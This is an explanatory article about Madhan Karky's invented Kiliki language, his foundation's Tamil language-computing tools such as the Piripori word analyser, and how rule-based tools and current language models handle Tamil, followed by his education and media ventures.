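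Many words are easy to work out from others. *Vibi* is "ear", *vibini* is "hear" and *vibivibini* is "listen". *Gaa* is "brother", so a father's brother is *pagaa* and a mother's brother is *magaa*. The kiLiki Blog's *My Family* (2020) explains that *thaa* means "he", "she" or "it" for any living thing, so learners don't have to think about gender.

Karky calls Kiliki the "world's easiest language", and Rajamouli repeated the claim at the launch. The regular spelling and family words should help. But learners must also master nine cases, thousands of unfamiliar words, and click sounds, which most people have never used as part of a word. A Tamil speaker would find the case endings much more natural than an English speaker would. Nobody seems to have compared how long people take to learn Kiliki and another simple invented language, such as Esperanto.

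### Kiliki since 2020

Around the launch, Karky told The Hindu that he wanted to release songs, comics and grammar books in Kiliki, create jobs for people who learned it and perhaps one day see a whole film in it. In *Hey, do you speak Kiliki?*, he told Deccan Chronicle that the work was at an early stage, and the newspaper reported that it would continue for another five years.

Sixteen of the Kiliki blog's 17 posts appeared between 20 February and 15 May 2020. The last, on words for directions, followed that December.

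The vocabulary may have stopped growing at about the same time. The dictionary had 3,000 words at the launch, and the team announced more than 500 additions in April 2020. That would have brought the total to about 3,500, the same figure Karky gave in June 2026. His profile also says he invented this 3,500-word language and its script for the film, but the film version had only about 750 words and no script.

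In June 2026 Karky wrote on his website that the Kiliki pages would soon move there. By July the site had the alphabet, dictionary, quiz, font and old lessons. The main grammar page was still marked "Coming soon", so learners had to piece the rules together from the blog, and there was no complete list of the original 40 rules.

It isn't clear whether anyone speaks Kiliki fluently. In April 2020 the blog reported that a first group of children in India, Australia and Malaysia could read and write short sentences after two weeks of lessons, and that a learner named Bhaskaran had written a song about sleep. Klingon, which is decades older and much more famous, has only about 50 or 60 fluent or nearly fluent speakers, according to André Müller, a Klingon speaker replying in Balasubramaniam L.'s forum thread in 2022.

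## The Karky Research Foundation, its Tamil tools and Karky's present roles

Karky and his wife, Nandini Karky, founded the Karky Research Foundation (KaReFo) in Chennai in 2013, the year he left Anna University. It is a charitable trust that makes free Tamil software and teaching materials. He heads its research and she heads its finances.

According to its *About* page, the Karky Research Foundation was founded as a trust to encourage research in language computing, offer training and advice in the field, find better ways to teach languages, and pay for the education of students who couldn't afford it.

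In 2018 Sharma reported that KaReFo was mostly self-funded, which probably means that Karky paid for much of it out of his film income. According to its *Donate* page, KaReFo now runs on donations, with no advertising or fees. The Tamil Virtual Academy, a state government body, also funded one of its projects from 2022 to 2024. KaReFo lists its tax and charity registrations under the heading "Every number, in one place", but not its income or spending, so it is hard to tell how much Karky still contributes.

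Sixteen people worked there in 2018. The current staff page lists 34 people, including the founders, but most of them also work for Karky's other organisations. The 34 include three linguists and five programmers or other technical staff. Most of the rest write, illustrate, edit or coordinate teaching materials.

### Taking a Tamil word apart

Karky told Sharma that a Tamil noun has 280 variations and a verb has more than a thousand. An English noun such as "tree" has only four written forms: tree, trees, tree's and trees'.

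The difference comes from the endings that Tamil adds to a root. *Maram* means "tree", *marangal* means "trees", and *marangalkulle*, one of Karky's examples, means "inside the trees". Traditional grammar has eight cases, which give a noun 16 forms across the singular and plural. Further endings that mean "too" or mark a question multiply that number.

This causes trouble for search engines that match exact words. Someone who searches for *maram* will miss a page that mentions only *marangal*, as Karky complained in Silverscreen India's *Madhan Karky’s Foundation Develops New Tamil Word Analyser Tool*. To address this, KaReFo developed Piripori, a morphological analyser that splits a word into its root and the parts added to it. If a search engine stores each word with its root, a search for *maram* can find all its forms.

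Tamil also joins whole words together, and the join can change their spelling. *Porkudam*, "gold pot", combines *pon* ("gold") and *kudam* ("pot"). No dictionary can list every such compound, so an analyser has to work backwards:

1. It looks up *porkudam* and doesn't find it.
2. It tries cutting the word at different points and finds *kudam* in the dictionary, which leaves *por*.
3. It applies a spelling rule. Before a *k*, this *r* can replace an *n* or an *l* at the end of the first word, so the original was *pon* or *pol*.
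4. It looks up both. *Pon* is a common noun and *pol* isn't, so it chooses *pon* and returns "gold" and "pot".

A search for *kudam* can now find a page about a *porkudam*, and a translation program can translate the two words. Piripori split *porkudam* correctly, but when Sharma tried it in Google Translate in 2018, the program only respelled it in English letters.

The same method can go wrong with names. Karky gave the example of a sentence about a minister called Ponmudi. A program could split his name into *pon* and *mudi* and translate it as "Minister Goldhair". The split is valid Tamil, so another spelling rule won't help. The program has to recognize that the word is a name, and in 2018 KaReFo was still working on that.

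### An award and some large numbers

The Tamil Nadu government gave Piripori the Chief Minister's Tamil Computing Award for 2017, which Karky received in 2019. Karky Research Foundation's *Chief Minister’s Tamil Computing Award 2017* credits eight developers who worked under his guidance: Kanniyammal, Manju, Swathi, Sindhu, Anitha, Aarthy, Elanchezhiyan and Rajapandian.

In Deccan Chronicle's *Madhan Karky receives CM award for Tamil computing*, Karky said the program had 280 rules for nouns, 880 for verbs and 50 for compounds. His figure of 280 variations for a noun may be the number of noun rules. The Karky Research Foundation traces the rules to the *Tholkaappiyam*, the oldest surviving Tamil grammar.

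Karky also said that Piripori could analyse 150,000 words in six seconds, and could therefore index a library of 15,000 books in 20 seconds. These figures are inconsistent. At 25,000 words a second, the program would analyse 500,000 words in 20 seconds, or about 33 words per book. If each book had 50,000 words, indexing the library would take more than eight hours.

The program could save time by analysing each distinct word only once, but it would still need more than 20 seconds for a large library. Raja (2026), in *VerChol*, counted 1.85 million distinct words in the Tamil Wikipedia alone, which Piripori would take 74 seconds to analyse.

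Karky put the program's coverage at 71 percent. If that means the share of words in ordinary text that it can analyse, it fails on nearly three in ten. Neither he nor KaReFo explained what text they used or how many of the analyses were correct.

Sources also disagree about which of two KaReFo tools has 350 million word forms. Sharma attributed the figure to Piripori in June 2018, but Karky attributes it to Chol, KaReFo's dictionary, in his June 2026 profile, as does an academic profile on karky.in (2026). The figure more likely belongs to Piripori, because Piripori is an analyser and deals with word forms, while a dictionary mainly lists roots. The two tools probably work together, which may explain the confusion.

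The 350 million figure is also uncertain, because in 2019 KaReFo claimed only "more than" 100 million forms for Piripori. Chol had about 350,000 words in 2018, which would produce 98 million forms if all of them were nouns with 280 forms each, close to the lower figure. To reach 350 million, each word would need an average of 1,000 forms, which is Karky's number for verbs, though compounds could make up some of the difference. Both figures count forms that the rules allow, most of which nobody has ever written.

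### Chol and the Kindle dictionaries

Karky called Chol the foundation for all of KaReFo's other tools. It gives meanings in Tamil and English and ranks words by how common they are and how pleasant they sound, using the scores he developed for lyrics.

According to KaReFo, the dictionary grew from 30,000 words in 2013 to 400,000 by 2016, one million by 2021 and 1.4 million by 2025 or 2026. The 2016 figure seems a little high, since Karky told Sharma in June 2018 that the dictionary had 350,000 words. The current total includes technical terms and words from ancient literature, in 37 subject areas. Volunteers help write definitions, find examples and suggest Tamil terms for things that don't have one yet.

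Amazon added KaReFo's Tamil-to-English, English-to-Tamil and Tamil-to-Tamil dictionaries to its Kindle e-readers in March 2017. A reader can look up a word without leaving the book.

KaReFo also worked with the state government, the University of Madras and other partners on Sorkuvai, a public collection of Tamil words. Before its launch, Karky told Silverscreen India that the collection had more than 340,000 words and was growing by about 200 a day.

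Two further projects deal with how words relate to each other. Karky Research Foundation's *Research since 2013* describes Valai, a database in which people record that one thing is a kind, part or cause of another, or a tool for it. Kurivi, which KaReFo built with the Tamil Virtual Academy, labels the words in a sentence by their grammar and role, much as Karky's group at CEG did when it turned sentences into graphs of concepts.

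### Rules or data?

Piripori follows rules that people wrote. The alternative is a statistical system, which learns patterns from a large amount of text. Karky told Sharma in 2018 that good Tamil software should be "70-80% rule based" and about 20 percent statistical.

His main reason was that nobody could predict what a statistical system would do. It might translate a sentence wrongly because two documents happened to be similar. With a rule-based program, a linguist can look for the rule that caused an error and correct it.

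He also thought Tamil was too complicated for the methods large companies were using. He said Google Translate worked only 15 percent of the time in Tamil, although he didn't describe a test. Tamil's many word forms can make it harder for a program to learn the language. If an English text contains the word "tree" 280 times, a Tamil translation might spread those uses over dozens of forms, so a program that treats each form as a separate word has far fewer examples of each one to learn from.

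Karky's other example was *padi*, which he said has 25 to 30 meanings, including "step", "read" and a unit of measure. Rules can separate some of these meanings. *Padithaan* has a verb ending and means "he read", while *padiyil* has a noun ending and can mean "on the step". But "step" and "measure" are both nouns and take the same endings. To choose between them, a program has to use the rest of the sentence, and nobody can write rules for every possible sentence. The example supports learning from data at least as much as it does rules.

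Devadath V V, a computational linguist at a chatbot company in Bengaluru, agreed with Karky that the big companies gave too little thought to how Indian languages are built. But Devadath explained to Sharma that they worked that way because they could collect a lot of data, and a system that learns from data is easy to scale up.

Rules also work poorly for new words. Nareashkaan (2025) raised this problem in a dissertation on Tamil word analysis and proposed predicting the root with a neural network. People constantly borrow and invent words, and many type Tamil in English letters with English words mixed in, a style known as Tanglish. In October 2026 a group of developers opened a Tamil chatbot to the public. In the first two days, 45 percent of visitors' messages were in Tanglish and only 13 percent in Tamil script. Tanglish has no standard spelling, so a program based on an ancient grammar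 would have difficulty even recognizing the words.

### How current models handle Tamil

That chatbot was an early version of Agaram 2.5B, a small language model that Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (*Agaram 2.5B*, 2026) trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. Of these tokens, 58 percent were Tamil. The team spent about $13,900 on computing and paid services, including the cost of an earlier model.

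The finished model scored 56.9 out of 100 on chrF when translating into Tamil and 55.4 when translating into English. Sarvam-1, an Indian model of similar size, scored 49.2 into Tamil. chrF compares short runs of letters in the model's translation with those in a human translation. This suits Tamil because a word with the right root and the wrong ending gets partial credit. But a good translation loses points if it uses different words from the human one, so the score isn't the percentage of sentences translated correctly.

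Agaram is much weaker on facts, and Kumaresan and colleagues warn people not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Older models adapted from English ones have problems too. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, a July 2026 study of one such model, Tamil-LLaMA, found that it could write natural Tamil but struggled with differences in sentence structure and vocabulary.

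The leading commercial models are far larger. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists its Claude models' scores on a general-knowledge test in different languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4 percent in Hindi, 99.2 percent in Bengali and 98.5 percent in Yoruba. Tamil isn't in the table, but it has much more text online than Yoruba, so its score is probably close to these. The test is multiple-choice, so it mainly measures whether a model understands the question, and a model that does well on it could still write awkward Tamil.

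OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a harder test, with 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including Tamil. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, so low scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles everyday Tamil. OpenAI also warned against using the results to compare languages, because each language has different questions.

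Karky's figure of 70 to 80 percent now looks much too high for translation and conversation. Models trained on text can do both, and they can use context to distinguish the meanings of *padi*. In 2018 he expected KaReFo to need another two or three years to build a proper Tamil translation tool. The tools he lists on his website in 2026 still don't include one that translates whole sentences.

He was right that Tamil's structure would cause problems for systems designed around English. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family from 2024, splits an average Tamil word into 9.44 tokens and an English word into 1.35. Tamil text therefore fills the model's limited context window about seven times as fast as English text with the same number of words. Kumaresan and colleagues designed a token vocabulary for Tamil that reduced its average to 1.55 tokens per word.

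Other researchers are putting grammar back into this step. Raja splits words with a root dictionary, a list of endings and rules for how words join, much as Piripori does. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition*, an August 2026 paper, adds special tokens for the consonants that link Tamil words. In both cases the rules only prepare the text, and the model still has to learn the language from examples.

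Rules also remain useful for spelling. In formal Tamil, *avanukku* ("to him") gains a final *k* before a word that starts with *k*, so "gave to him" is *avanukkuk koduthaan*. A grammar book can explain this in one line. *Contextual Tamil Spelling and Grammar Correction Using Progressively Fine-Tuned Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers*, a September 2026 paper on a system that learns corrections from examples, reports that the system's errors in joining words clustered where nouns with this "to" ending came before certain verbs. The training data had too few examples of this difficult pattern. A small set of rules could catch such mistakes and tell students why the extra letter is there.

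### Schools, songs and television advertising

Karky's first education company, Mellinam Education, started in 2008, before KaReFo. It makes Tamil storybooks, songbooks and word games for children under the name iPaatti.

Karky is also a director of DooPaaDoo, an online platform for independent Tamil music, which karky.in dates to 2015. Online biographies give April 2016 for its public launch. In 2021 he co-founded Canvas Space, which makes interactive advertisements for internet-connected televisions.

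The Karky Tamil Academy, which he and Nandini Karky set up in 2018, applies KaReFo's research in classrooms. Its Payil curriculum covers listening, speaking, reading, writing and vocabulary, and sets out what a learner should be able to do by the end of each level. Karky says the academy's courses reach people in more than 35 countries. KaReFo says the curriculum runs from lower kindergarten to Level 12, but has published it only up to Level 5. The higher levels, which include literature and formal grammar, are still in preparation.

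Karky Tamil Academy also supplies schools with Thambaa Tamil Labs, a digital platform with six modules. The academy says the modules include more than 1,600 e-books, 60 games and 350 songs. Some of the songs explain scientific subjects such as photosynthesis and thermodynamics.

Karky's academic profile from June 2026 lists more than 25 schools and 7,000 learners using the labs, while his general profile lists more than 40 schools and 9,000 learners. The higher figures may be more recent, though both profiles are from the same month. The website's question-and-answer page uses the lower figures. All of these figures come from Karky's organisations, and they don't measure how often the children use the labs or how much Tamil they learn.

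### Karky's roles in 2026

In June 2026 Karky was leading KaReFo and the Karky Tamil Academy while continuing to write for films. His website also lists him as founder of Mellinam and DooPaaDoo and co-founder of Canvas Space. The academic profile names only KaReFo and the academy as organisations he leads, so he may be little involved in running the other three day to day.

Karky has also written the story, screenplay, dialogue and songs for his first video game, *Son of Thanjai*, an action-adventure about an 11th-century king of the Chola Empire in southern India. Ayelet Studio, a Chennai company with 30 people, is developing it. The studio claimed it would be the first major game with Tamil audio, according to The Hollywood Reporter India.

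The studio had not announced a release date when it showed the game that June. In August it set the release for spring 2027 on PlayStation 5, Xbox Series consoles and PC, according to Gematsu's *Son of Thanjai launches in spring 2027* (2026). Karky's general profile wrongly describes the game as already "released for Xbox and PlayStation".
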